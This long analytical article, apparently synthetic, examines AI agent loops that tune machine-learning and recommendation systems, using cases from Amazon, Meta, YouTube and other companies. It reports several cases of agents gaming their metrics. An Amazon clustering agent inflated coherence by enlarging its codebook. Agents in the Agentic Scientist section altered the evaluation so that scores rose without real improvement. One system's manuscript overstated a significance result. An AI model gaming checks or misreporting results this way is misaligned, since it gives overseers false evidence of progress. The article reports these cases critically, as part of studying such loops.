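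In the last failure, the clustering agent fixated on the metric. It found that it could raise weighted coherence by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. More codes mean smaller clusters, and books in a small cluster are more alike. Suppose there are ten million books and three levels. With 100 codes per level, there are a million possible clusters at the deepest level, or an average of ten books each. With 1,000 codes there are a billion, so most books could end up alone. In Amazon's runs, the deep levels did break up into clusters of a single book, which are useless for finding related ones.

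In response, the engineers restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability. They wanted clusters that were coherent, mostly of one genre and reasonably large, but none of the 15 runs met all three criteria. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the criteria is structural. That may be true, but a search that repeats its failures and gets stuck on small changes is weak evidence that no solution exists. The finding was still useful because it led an engineer to stop looking for a better model and design a processing step to run after the model instead.

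### A loop with three agents

For the embedding system, the engineers added two agents to Karpathy's design. Each trial now goes as follows:

1. The Researcher, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the task, the best script so far, summaries of recent trials and any current directive. It writes a complete new training script.
2. The Code Fixer, which runs on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, looks for faults that would waste the trial and rewrites the script to remove them.
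3. The system trains the model, and an evaluator that no agent can edit computes Recall@6.
4. If the score beats the incumbent's by a set margin, the new script replaces it and any directive lapses.
5. If the best score has risen by less than 8% over the last five trials, the Criticizer, also on Opus 4.6, reads the history and writes a directive of two to five sentences. It suggests a different area to explore and leaves the code to the Researcher.
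6. The system adds the result to a file of instructions and findings that later runs inherit.

The 8% improvement is relative, so a loop at 5.48% has to reach about 5.92% within five trials to avoid a directive. The engineers found these values through experience. With a window of three trials, the Criticizer reacted to noise, and with a window of eight, it intervened too late.

The Code Fixer replaced a reviewer that described faults and left the Researcher to correct them. Under that arrangement, the reviewer once returned unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the Researcher put the same forbidden file operation back into its scripts six times. In its first deployment, the Code Fixer corrected 14 faults in one pass, including one that would have run a job meant for eight GPUs on a single GPU for over ten hours.

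The clustering system had no such check. It simply restored the previous version after a failed trial, and a person maintained its file of findings. Chandran and colleagues suggest a general rule from this: prevent failures when trials are expensive, and undo them when trials are cheap. In numbers, a check before each trial is worthwhile if

share of trials it rescues × cost of a failed trial > cost of the check

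Suppose an embedding trial costs $760, a clustering trial costs $1, and a check prevents half of all failures. If 18% of embedding trials fail, the check saves $68 per trial, far more than the cost of having a language model read a script. In the worst clustering run, where 37% of trials failed, the check would save 19 cents per trial, which might not cover its cost. The rule is based on two systems at one company, but the arithmetic applies anywhere.

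### From 3.79% to 6.90%

The embedding system's score rose in stages as the engineers gave the loop more freedom and more agents.

| Stage | Best Recall@6 | Relative to hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Researcher, settings and architecture only | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Researcher, free to rewrite the code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 |

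The loop stalled at 5.48%. The Researcher had spent five trials finding new ways to combine inputs that an earlier step had already compressed to 128 numbers per book. The Criticizer wrote that the gap was a problem of "input representation", "not a modeling problem", and told the Researcher to describe each book by the books that customers bought with it. The Researcher then built profiles that also included more distant connections, such as the books bought with those books. The score reached 5.98% within three trials, and further work on the profiles raised it to 6.90%.

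The directive led directly to about a third of the last stage's gain. The Researcher found the rest itself, but it might never have started on these profiles without the directive.

The Researcher made one important change without a directive. The hand-tuned system built its embeddings from joint purchases, which only about 17% of the books had, so it could never recommend the rest. During a trial of a different loss function, the Researcher noticed the gap and added a small network that estimates an embedding from a book's text. The system then covered 5.8 times as many books.

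Nobody had asked for wider coverage, although the Researcher could see the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. This is the best evidence from Amazon that an agent can find a problem its score does not measure. But the change did not improve Recall@6, so a loop that strictly applied the acceptance rule, which is based only on that number, would have rejected it. Chandran and colleagues do not explain why it was accepted.

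### How much of the gain holds up

The 6.90% figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average across the dates is 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Using the average reduces the improvement over manual tuning from 82% to 63%. With ordinary random variation, the best of 11 dates should be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, but this one is 2.6 above. The winner's curse may explain the difference if the loop chose this model for its score on that date.

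Even the average is far above 3.79%, so the model is almost certainly better at predicting purchases than the hand-tuned one. The size of the improvement is less certain because the hand-tuned version has no average over several dates. Variation between dates also makes the directive's 0.50-point gain harder to judge. Much of that variation cancels out if the loop scored all its candidates on the same date, but if it used different dates, the gain could be partly luck.

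It is also unclear how much each agent contributed. The engineers added the agents one after another, so each stage started with everything the loop had already learned. Chandran and colleagues point out that the lone Researcher had stopped improving, however many trials it ran. But Zhong and colleagues warn that two runs of the same agent can end with clearly different scores, even with identical seeds and hardware. A better test would restart the loop several times from the 5.48% version, with and without the Criticizer.

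The comparison with manual tuning was also uneven. The hand-tuned version took four engineer-weeks, while the agents' runs were spread over about ten weeks. People spent part of that time designing the agents that broke the plateau. The 60 trials took 9 to 19 hours each, or 540 to 1,140 hours in total, on machines with several GPUs. Engineers with ten more weeks and the same machines would probably have improved their version as well.

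Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks, but they include the embedding trials lost to faults and the repeats of known failures, along with the time people would have needed to run 220 experiments by hand. The first two are time lost by using a loop, so they should not count as savings. If each hour of a lost trial counts as an hour of an engineer's time, the faults alone contribute 97 to 205 hours, or 2.4 to 5.1 of the eight weeks. The last item assumes that engineers would have run all 220 experiments, but a skilled person would have skipped many of them. By the paper's own count, about 35% of the clustering trials were unproductive.

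Both scores are offline metrics, and Amazon had only begun to test the results on customers.

### Redirection by people

In the clustering system, a person changed the direction between runs. The agent first raised weighted coherence from 0.348 to 0.691 by itself. The person then moved to a larger set of books and added the genre requirement, and the best score was almost unchanged at 0.692. It fell to 0.633 when the person limited the system to the books' content, then rose to 0.735 when the person combined content with customer behaviour.

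Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents work well within an approach but need outside help to leave it. The scores only modestly support that view. The agent's first phase accounts for 89% of the total gain, though part of this may come from larger codebooks, which inflate the score. One of the person's two changes of input made the score worse, although it showed that content alone was not enough. People therefore also seem to need trial and error to find a good direction.

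Another long run had a similar pattern. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model over ten weeks, in roughly 100 experiments. The first 13 experiments produced nine improvements, but the next 29 produced only six, which added an average of 0.17 percentage points each.

The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, allowed changes to the code and told it to base its ideas on earlier work. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. Because the researchers took all three steps at once, the effect of each is unknown. A later intervention achieved less. When the researchers moved to a harder dataset and demanded bold structural ideas, only two of 18 experiments succeeded, together adding 0.26 points.

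This run also shows the risk of permanently ruling out experiments that failed once. Removing Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, improved the small model by 0.68 points, but adding it back improved a larger model on a harder dataset by 0.77 points. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each result held and retesting the most important results when those conditions change.

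### Why agents stay where they are

The acceptance rule is partly to blame, because a loop that keeps only its current best version cannot go back to an earlier one and try another route. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's caution to this rule, though they did not test another. A more elaborate search does not necessarily help. In *FML-bench* (2026), which covers 18 machine-learning research tasks, Karpathy's simple hill climbing did as well overall as an agent that searches a tree of alternatives, and both did much better than four other designs.

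Agents also fail to act on what they notice. Near the end of its run, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the existing one. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviews of the agents' work were consistently negative, but neither agent abandoned its approach. They could have handed the problem to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

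An agent that judges its own progress may never detect a stall. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a loop that worked on a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own cycles. It approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. A cycle passed if it produced a new analysis, so even an analysis of the stagnation could count as a success. Amazon's Criticizer avoids this problem because it steps in based on a number the agents cannot edit.

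### Whether a critic can be automated

Detecting a stall is easy to automate, but choosing a better direction is harder. *AdaEvolve* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a language model can choose a better direction. Its system evolves several populations of programs and tracks recent improvement. When all the populations stall, a separate language model reads the problem, the evaluator's code and the failed attempts, and proposes a new approach.

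One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. In one run, the score was stuck at 2.5414 for eight iterations. The model then suggested a standard numerical method for adjusting all the circles' positions, and the next iteration scored 2.6095. Over three runs, the full system averaged 2.629, compared with 2.521 without this guidance. On a signal-processing problem, removing the guidance lowered the score from 0.718 to 0.548. The paper also reports an average of 0.698 for the full system on that problem, so the true difference may be slightly smaller. Both comparisons are better controlled than Amazon's stages, but they cover only two problems.

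Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, got less encouraging results on Karpathy's task. They compared a plain loop with three versions that had outside help. In the first, a language model reviewed progress every five trials, gave advice and froze settings that seemed exhausted. In the second, a language model also wrote new search code for the loop, and the third kept the code-writing model but dropped the regular advice. Each run had 30 trials, and the table shows how far the score fell (lower is better).

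| Version | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 |
| With advice | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 |
| With advice and new search code | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 |
| With new search code only | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 |

All the large gains came from runs that tried a smaller batch size, which allows more training steps in five minutes. The plain loop tried a larger batch, saw it fail and never tried a smaller one. In one run it failed 22 times in a row. The adviser made this worse by freezing the batch size after the larger batch had failed, which ruled out the change that would have helped most. An adviser can therefore block a good direction if it treats one failed attempt as proof that the whole idea is exhausted.

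Qu and Lu credit the new search code with a fivefold improvement, and some of it stopped the loop from repeating itself. But in the last version, the new code never ran successfully, and two of the three runs still found the smaller batch. Chance could explain much of the difference. Karpathy's own agent also found the smaller batch without such code, and halving the batch size was the first improvement it kept in an early session.

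*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a critic that is less likely to make this mistake. It receives all of its earlier suggestions and their results, and it can keep a direction open after a failed attempt. In a run of 50 iterations, the critic stepped in three times and proposed nine directions. The first direction failed on the agent's first attempt and produced a new best score on the second.

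Agents can also change direction too readily. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a supervising agent reviews another agent's recent experiments to check whether it drops ideas before it understands why they failed or persists with a hopeless method. The supervisor also helps the agent write a rule for when to move on. Amazon's condition of five trials and 8% is a simple rule of this kind.

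### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, has tried to build a wider search into the loop. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Scientist* that autonomous agents suffer from short-sighted hill climbing, which can reduce them to flexible tools for tuning hyperparameters. In their system, several workers explore different ideas in parallel. For each idea, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric of conditions that a valid test must meet, and a second agent runs the experiments. The workers share their conclusions, but the system can periodically clear this shared memory, keeping only the best program, so that old conclusions do not limit new ideas.

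In one case the system found a new direction without human help. The task was to improve a method that turns documents into small add-ons for a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the documents. Long documents need several add-ons, and the model tended to mix up their facts. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 5, tried new architectures, extra training goals and other ways to merge the add-ons, but accuracy stayed at or below 51.7%. They then made the merging depend on the question, and accuracy rose to 90.8%. Two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%.

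This was a real change of approach, but people had chosen the problem, and the test (finding one of up to four numbers hidden in a long text) was artificial. It also depended on the model, as the same system never reached 50% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Adding workers did not reliably help. On a task that trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, two workers matched the best score of one in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. Lange and colleagues suggest that larger groups may concentrate on the same local changes. Sharing memory made the search faster but did not significantly improve the final scores.

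People played a larger part in the one paper the researchers submitted to a conference, which accepted it. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, and later moved the work from image classification to control tasks. The system devised the technical changes and ran most of the experiments. Its manuscript claimed that the new method was significantly better than the standard one, although the two performed about equally well. People corrected this and other errors before submission.

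In two of three runs on the mathematics task, agents running on Kimi K3 raised the score without improving the training. They changed the evaluation so that it had the trained model answer each question several times and scored only the most common answer. The instructions did not explicitly forbid this, and neither the evaluator nor the rubrics caught it. The researchers found it when they checked the programs by hand. An automated critic that saw only the scores would have counted these runs as progress and had no reason to intervene.

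## Whether offline gains reach customers

A model can do better on fresh test data and still make no difference to the people who use it. Companies that tune recommendations, search results or adverts aim to influence what customers do, but they run their loops on offline metrics. These are scores computed on stored data, such as last month's clicks, without exposing real users to the change. The gains in Amazon's book recommendations were still offline scores and had not yet been shown to affect customers.

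### Why teams tune on stored data

An A/B test on real users comes much closer to the target, but it takes days or weeks, uses traffic that other tests need, and exposes customers to candidates that may be bad. An offline test takes minutes or hours and can evaluate every candidate on the same data. In practice, according to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), offline estimates remove most candidates, and only the few that remain go into a live experiment.

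Offline results can differ from results with customers because stored data only record how people reacted to what the old system showed them. Suppose a film service has always recommended thrillers to a customer who would love documentaries. A new model that recommends a documentary gets no credit offline, because the customer never had the chance to click on one. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists this exposure bias among the factors that offline evaluation neglects, along with how recommendations influence what people do later.

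Better data would close only part of the gap. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that even perfect records might miss the effects of the interface and long-term satisfaction. With the incomplete records teams actually have, how they split the data into training and test sets can change which system scores best.

A metric may also ignore something the business needs. AUC, a common score for ranking models, is the chance that the model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. If a model doubled all its predicted click probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but an advertising system that based its bids on those probabilities would bid twice as much. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) at the video company Kuaishou found in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* that models with a higher AUC could have biased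 predictions of this kind. They gave their agents a separate type of task to diagnose such problems.

Averaging can also keep offline gains from reaching customers. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) cites a case at Netflix in which large offline improvements brought no online gains, because the overall scores hid differences between types of content.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, measured how an offline metric tracked customer behavior at OTTO, an online retailer. They trained one model that they could shift between predicting clicks and predicting orders, then showed five settings to five random groups of users for two weeks. Their offline metric, Recall@20, works like Amazon's Recall@6 but measures how often the next item clicked is among the top 20. A 1% increase in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% increase in the click rate but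 a 0.2% fall in the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an order. Total sales still rose, so Recall@20 was a reasonable proxy for sales but a bad one for conversion. The result covers five settings of a single model, and the relationship might not hold for a model that an agent has rewritten.

A/B tests have biases of their own. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games company Roblox, describe one in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025). A new model in a small test learns from data that the old model shaped, so its effect can be quite different once it serves everybody.

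### Calibrating a proxy on past tests

A company that has run many A/B tests can check which cheap measures moved together with the result it wanted. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, did this for a Netflix programme that wanted to increase plays. Clicks come before plays and are easier to influence. Across 15 past tests with 50 variants, about 60% of the variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks and about 25% had one on plays. Chou combines the two measured effects:

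blended effect = *a* × effect on clicks + (1 − *a*) × effect on plays

The weight *a* is higher if true effects on clicks closely tracked true effects on plays in past tests, and lower if the new test is large enough to measure plays well. For a typical Netflix test, with about five million users per group, *a* was 0.52. It was 1 for tests with fewer than about two million users per group and about 0.1 for the largest tests.

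Chou's simulations also show that when a change had no effect on the real goal, a team that looked only at the proxy was more likely to launch it by mistake as the test got larger, unless the proxy tracked the goal perfectly. A larger test detects a real effect on clicks more reliably, even if that effect does nothing for plays. Any loop faces this danger, because collecting more data reduces errors due to chance without making the proxy any better.

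*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that measures that respond quickly tend to track the long-term goal less well, which makes good proxies hard to find. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a method for combining several proxies into one.

These methods use measurements from live tests, whereas a tuning loop needs a score from stored data, but the same principle applies. A team can compare the offline scores of past launches with their online results and give more weight to the scores that agreed with those results. One weakness is that past launches cover only the kinds of change people made, and an agent may try others.

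### Meta's search-ranking campaign

The most detailed account of a loop whose result reached users comes from Meta. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used agents to improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type.

Their first version optimised a click metric, the area under the precision-recall curve. It kept 10 of 64 changes on this model and 5 of 43 on another that ranks autocomplete suggestions. But the offline gains did not reliably carry over to users. The metric put too much weight on easy predictions, such as clicks by people who already knew where they wanted to go. The loop was also slow because it tried one candidate at a time, and each took 6 to 10 hours. About a third of the agent's edits were malformed, which Li and colleagues blame on giving it the whole unsorted history of experiments.

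For the second version, they chose a new score based on how offline metrics and user behaviour had moved together in earlier experiments:

weighted error = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The downstream error measures how well the model predicts what people do after the click. Both errors are normalised entropies, which compare the model's prediction loss with that of always guessing the average rate, so lower is better. Each round of the new loop had six steps:

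1. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas in Meta's code and in published papers.
2. A second call to the same model chose seven changes.
3. Seven calls in parallel each wrote the code for one change.
4. The system trained the seven candidates, along with an unchanged model as a check on noise. Each run used 64 GPUs and typically took about three and a half hours.
5. A candidate passed if its weighted error was at least 0.0005 lower than that of the unchanged model.
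6. Failed ideas went onto a list of things not to try again.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Duration | 31 days, 131 rounds |
| Candidates scored | 1,097 |
| Candidates accepted | 325 (29.6%) |
| Noise-check runs | 155 |
| Computing | About 360,000 GPU-hours |
| Weighted error | 0.6611 to 0.6388 |
| Search volume in the A/B test | +0.23% (± 0.15) |

The A/B test lasted about a week. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in searches runs from 0.08% to 0.38%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The new model also beat a refreshed version of the old one, which suggests that newer training data do not explain the gain. Other measures of what people did after searching moved in the right direction.

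However, the page also took longer to appear. The weighted error did not include speed, so the agent was not optimizing for it, and Meta accepted the slowdown in exchange for more engagement. The same kind of omission led Listen Labs' agent to remove a timing feature, but Meta's live test measured speed and so revealed the slowdown.

The weighted error fell by 3.4% and searches rose by 0.23%. The first figure measures prediction error and the second measures behaviour, so there is no reason to expect them to change by the same percentage, and the difference doesn't mean that most of the gain failed to reach users.

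At $3 per GPU-hour, the rental price Karpathy gives for nanochat, the campaign would cost about $1.1 million, or $3,300 per accepted change. A company with Meta's traffic may well find 0.23% more searches worth that, but few others would. Li and colleagues report that the loop found its best model well before the end, so a stopping rule could have saved part of the cost.

People made some of the decisions that mattered most. They worked out what was wrong with the click metric and replaced it. They suggested ideas when progress stalled, and in the first version they redirected the agent after it failed eight times in a row to tune the optimizer. They also reviewed the final model and ran the A/B test.

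The acceptance rate rose from 15.6% in the first version to 29.6% in the second. Meta changed the score, the agent's instructions and the amount of computing at the same time, so it is unclear how much the calibrated score contributed. One successful model shows that a loop using this score can produce a real gain, but it doesn't show how often a lower weighted error would lead to one.

The two largest gains came from ordinary settings that a classical search could also have tuned, although Li and colleagues emphasise architectural ideas the team had never tried. Reducing a form of label smoothing, which softens the answers the model trains on, lowered the weighted error by 0.0041. Removing the smoothing altogether and giving the downstream task more weight in training lowered the error by another 0.0038.

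### How many accepted changes were noise?

Li and colleagues based the 0.0005 threshold on the average difference between past noise-check runs. They do not estimate how many useless changes would pass it, so the following calculation is not from their paper. It assumes that 0.0005 is the mean absolute difference between two identical runs and that the noise is normally distributed.

1. The mean absolute value of normal noise is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs is therefore 0.0005/0.80 = 0.00063.
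2. A useless candidate passes if chance puts its error at least 0.0005 below that of the unchanged model, which is 0.80 standard deviations.
3. The probability of this is about 21%.
4. If all 1,097 candidates were useless, about 230 would pass.

A higher threshold would reduce this number quickly:

| Threshold | Useless changes that pass | Out of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 21% | 233 |
| 0.0010 | 5.5% | 61 |
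| 0.0015 | 0.8% | 9 |

The figure of 230 is a worst case, not an estimate of how many of Meta's 325 accepted changes were useless. Some candidates were clearly harmful, with errors several percent higher, and would almost never pass. Others were real improvements, since chance alone would be unlikely to produce 325 acceptances.

The calculation gives little reason to doubt the total improvement. With this much noise, the luckiest of 1,252 identical runs would score only about 0.0015 better than average, whereas the weighted error fell by 0.0224. The score could still be misleading because the loop used the same evaluation data throughout, but the final model also won the A/B test, which used neither those data nor that score.

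The A/B test compared two complete models, so it does not show which of the accepted changes helped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steps they kept made the weighted error worse, and they describe the 325 acceptances as search decisions. Useless changes still make the model harder to maintain, and any that add computation may have contributed to the slower page, although the paper does not trace the cause.

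A second test would remove most of the useless changes that pass the first. If the system retrained each winner alongside a new unchanged model and required it to win again, about 4.5% of useless changes (50 of 1,097) would pass both tests. The second test would require roughly 30% more candidate runs. It would also reject some small but real improvements, which was the drawback of strict rules in Hu and Tang's experiments.

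### Three other systems in use

Three other companies have described agents that work on live recommendation systems. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes one that NetEase uses on DASHEN, a gaming-community app. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) reports on three business lines at Tencent. The table compares these agents with Meta's.

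| System | What the agents did | What people decided | Reported online result | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Proposed, trained and accepted changes | The score, the final model, the A/B test | +0.23% searches | One A/B test with a confidence interval |
| YouTube | The same, and also chose and ran A/B tests | The initial idea and the final review | Site-wide gains of up to 0.08% | A/B tests with confidence intervals |
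| AutoLR | Everything from reading papers to packaging a candidate | Which packages to test and launch | 1.0% to 1.7% more viewing time in eight of nine reviews | A/B tests without confidence intervals |
| RecSys Factory | Set steps such as preparing data, training and analysis | Changes to live rankings, and fixes for failed runs | 10% to 31% more advertising revenue per view in four of seven regions | A/B tests without confidence intervals for each region |

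The sizes of these gains are not comparable because YouTube's agents were improving a mature system with billions of users, while Tencent's model replaced a set of fixed rules.

### YouTube's two loops

YouTube automated the most, because its agents also manage the live tests. An offline agent resumes work every five minutes, proposing changes and scoring them on stored data. Once a day, an online agent ranks all the candidates, starts A/B tests of the best and stops tests that look unpromising. Both agents read the same journal of earlier candidates' offline and online results, so the offline agent can avoid kinds of change that scored well on stored data but then failed with users.

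The agents could also change the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model learns to predict. A model that predicts only clicks has a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. A loop that scored candidate rewards on prediction error would therefore tend to choose whatever was easiest to predict. Wang and colleagues scored new rewards on how well the model's predictions matched long watches, a measure whose definition stays the same when the reward changes.

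The paper lists nine changes to two parts of the site. Eight significantly improved the main measure for their own part, and six of those also improved the site-wide measure. The remaining change improved neither, but it was meant to speed up training and made it four times as fast.

In one case, the online agent tuned four settings of the reward entirely through live tests, without a proxy. In two weeks it found a combination that improved both measures, after people had failed to find one in several months. Few companies have enough traffic to tune this way.

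On average, the agents' changes beat 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on the site-wide measure and 73% on the local one. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing agents with people. But the agents ran around 100 experiments a week, compared with between 1 and 10 in an engineer's workflow. Each model took the same amount of computing to train either way, so the agents used perhaps 10 to 100 times as much in total. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many live tests failed. The more tests a company runs, the more the winner's curse inflates the best results, and ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for this.

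### Lucky baselines at NetEase

AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations on two DASHEN feeds and accepted about 4% of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues add up the gains from the nine launch reviews to get 10.83% more viewing time, but they warn that this sum is not a combined effect. The reviews covered different packages in two feeds, and the researchers don't report how many other packages failed their A/B tests.

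NetEase's records also do not reliably link each live result to the offline experiments behind it, so no one can check whether candidates with better offline scores did better with users. A team would need to know this to calibrate its offline score.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Their system could adjust its acceptance threshold to the noise between repeated runs, but this feature was off, so a single lucky run could make a candidate the new baseline. Later candidates would then build on a change that might be useless. They call this the "KEEP ratchet", because the record shows steady progress whether or not the improvements are real. Retraining an unchanged model in every round, as Meta did, keeps one lucky score from becoming a permanent standard, but it does not remove the useless change from the code.

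Engineers still choose what to test on users, so the ratchet mainly wastes experiments and is unlikely to send a bad model live. It would be more dangerous in a system that automatically launched the models it selected.

### Operators in charge at Tencent

RecSys Factory is more a set of automated procedures than a search loop, with agents making choices at fixed points. In its telecoms business, a model replaced long-standing rules. Advertising revenue per view rose by between 10% and 31% in four regions and hardly changed in three. This supports using a model instead of rules, but provides little evidence about whether agents tune a model better than people do. For nine customer groups at a second phone carrier, the analysis suggested that the model would lose money, and the operators went back to the rules.

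In the second business, staff adjust the weight of each item on a page every day. The system replayed 8.44 million stored requests to predict the effects of new weights. It forecast daily revenue gains of 18% to 47% for each of four items, and the operators adopted three of the changes. Ao and colleagues say that revenue over the next 14 days moved in the predicted direction, but they don't say by how much.

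The same work found a simple reason for offline and live results to differ. One item's weight in the live system was 67 times lower than the value staff had set, because separate software that limits traffic was overriding that value. A forecast based on the value staff had set would have been badly wrong, no matter how good the model was.

The third business uses a model to choose customers for marketing. Ao and colleagues report no online gain for it because another team measures the results. They report that a check before training found three faults in the input data that would have spoiled the model. They also say that setting up a new business line now takes about 3 days instead of 14, but these figures are from memory, with no controlled comparison.

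### What nobody has measured

None of these companies gave a human team the same computing budget as the agents. Meta's advertising division came closer by comparing its agent with senior engineers. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026) report that the agent completed several times as many experiments per week of an engineer's time. They give no exact figure, and the comparison measures the labour saved, not what each side could achieve with the same machines. The model gains they report, of 0.44% to 2.56%, are all offline.

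A fair trial would be possible. Ten engineers who each proposed five changes per working day would produce about 1,100 candidates in a month, as many as Meta's agents did. Few companies would assign ten engineers to this, but a company could run a smaller trial by splitting one month's computing equally among a few engineers, an agent and a classical search. All three would start from the same model and use the same offline score, and the company would put each final model into the same A/B test.

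Such a trial would also need to record failures. At Kuaishou, 560 of 636 experiments (88%) beat the business baseline on AUC, but in the company's longest-running project, only 12 of the 197 experiments that built on earlier ones beat every comparable model they came from. Yang and colleagues report gains in their five latest A/B tests, including 0.3% to 0.8% more viewing time. To know how much an offline gain is worth, a company would need live results from a random sample of candidates that passed the offline test, including those engineers would not have chosen.

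## Loops with slow, costly or risky feedback

Many business processes have no offline metric to tune on. A company cannot replay last month's sales calls with a new script, and old factory records don't show how a batch would have turned out at a temperature nobody tried. Each trial therefore uses real customers or materials, and the result may take weeks. The loop can run only a few trials a month instead of about a hundred a night, so it loses its main advantage over people.

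### How long an A/B test takes

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula for the number of visitors that each version needs:

*n* = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

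Suppose 5% of visitors buy something and a company wants to detect a 2% relative rise, to 5.1%. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the difference to detect, δ, is 0.001, so each version needs 760,000 visitors. A site with 100,000 visitors a day needs 15 days to fill both groups, so it can run about 24 such tests a year, one after another.

| Relative rise to detect | Visitors per version | Days at 100,000 visitors a day | Tests a year, one at a time |
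|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,400 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 5% | 121,600 | 2.4 | 150 |
| 2% | 760,000 | 15 | 24 |
| 1% | 3,040,000 | 61 | 6 |
| 0.28% | 38.8 million | 776 | fewer than 1 |

Halving the difference quadruples the visitors needed, so once a loop has found the large improvements, the smaller ones that remain take longer to confirm. The last row is realistic. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) reports that a new model raised uncancelled bookings by 0.28% in a live test. Airbnb has enough traffic to detect a change that small, but the site in the example would need more than two years.

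The upper rows are optimistic, because a test shorter than a week may miss either weekday or weekend visitors, who behave differently. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), industry tests typically last from 3 days to 3 months. Travel sites need longer tests than social media sites, because people take longer to book a trip than to react to a post.

Large companies get around the limit by running many tests at the same time. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) describes more than a thousand running at once. The same visitor can take part in many tests if the changes don't affect one another. Parallel testing suits a loop that tunes many separate parts of a site, but a hill-climbing loop that needs each result before proposing the next change still gets only 24 steps a year.

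### Most product ideas fail

Kohavi and colleagues also collected published estimates of how often ideas improve the measure a company cares about. From these they calculated the false positive risk, which is the chance that a statistically significant improvement is not real:

false positive risk = 0.025 × (1 − *s*) / (0.025 × (1 − *s*) + power × *s*)

In this formula, *s* is the share of ideas that work, power is the chance of detecting an idea that works, and 0.025 is the chance that a useless idea passes as an improvement.

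| Source | Ideas that work | False positive risk at 80% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analyst | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The companies may count successes differently, and nobody knows the true rates. Still, the reported rates are not much higher than those of agents tuning software, which ranged from about 3% to 17% in the runs of Karpathy's loop. The difference is in the number of attempts. At a 10% success rate, a year of 24 tests would include 2.4 good ideas on average. The tests would detect about 1.9 of these and approve about 0.5 useless ones.

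A team can shorten its tests, but it then takes on the risks in the last column. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new landing page appeared to raise the conversion rate by 337%, from 3 of 82 visitors to 12 of 75. The result was statistically significant, yet they put its false positive risk at 63%, even assuming Microsoft's success rate. A test able to detect a 10% rise would have needed about 42,000 visitors per page. A loop that kept whatever scored best would have adopted the new page and recorded a 337% gain.

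### Bandits

Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, reduce the cost of a test by sending more visitors to the better version while the test is running. Thompson sampling is a common example:

1. For each version, the algorithm uses the visitors and purchases so far to estimate a range of plausible conversion rates.
2. When a visitor arrives, it draws one rate at random from each version's range.
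3. It shows the visitor the version with the higher draw, then updates the counts.

The ranges are wide at first, so both versions get visitors. As evidence accumulates, the worse version rarely wins the draw.

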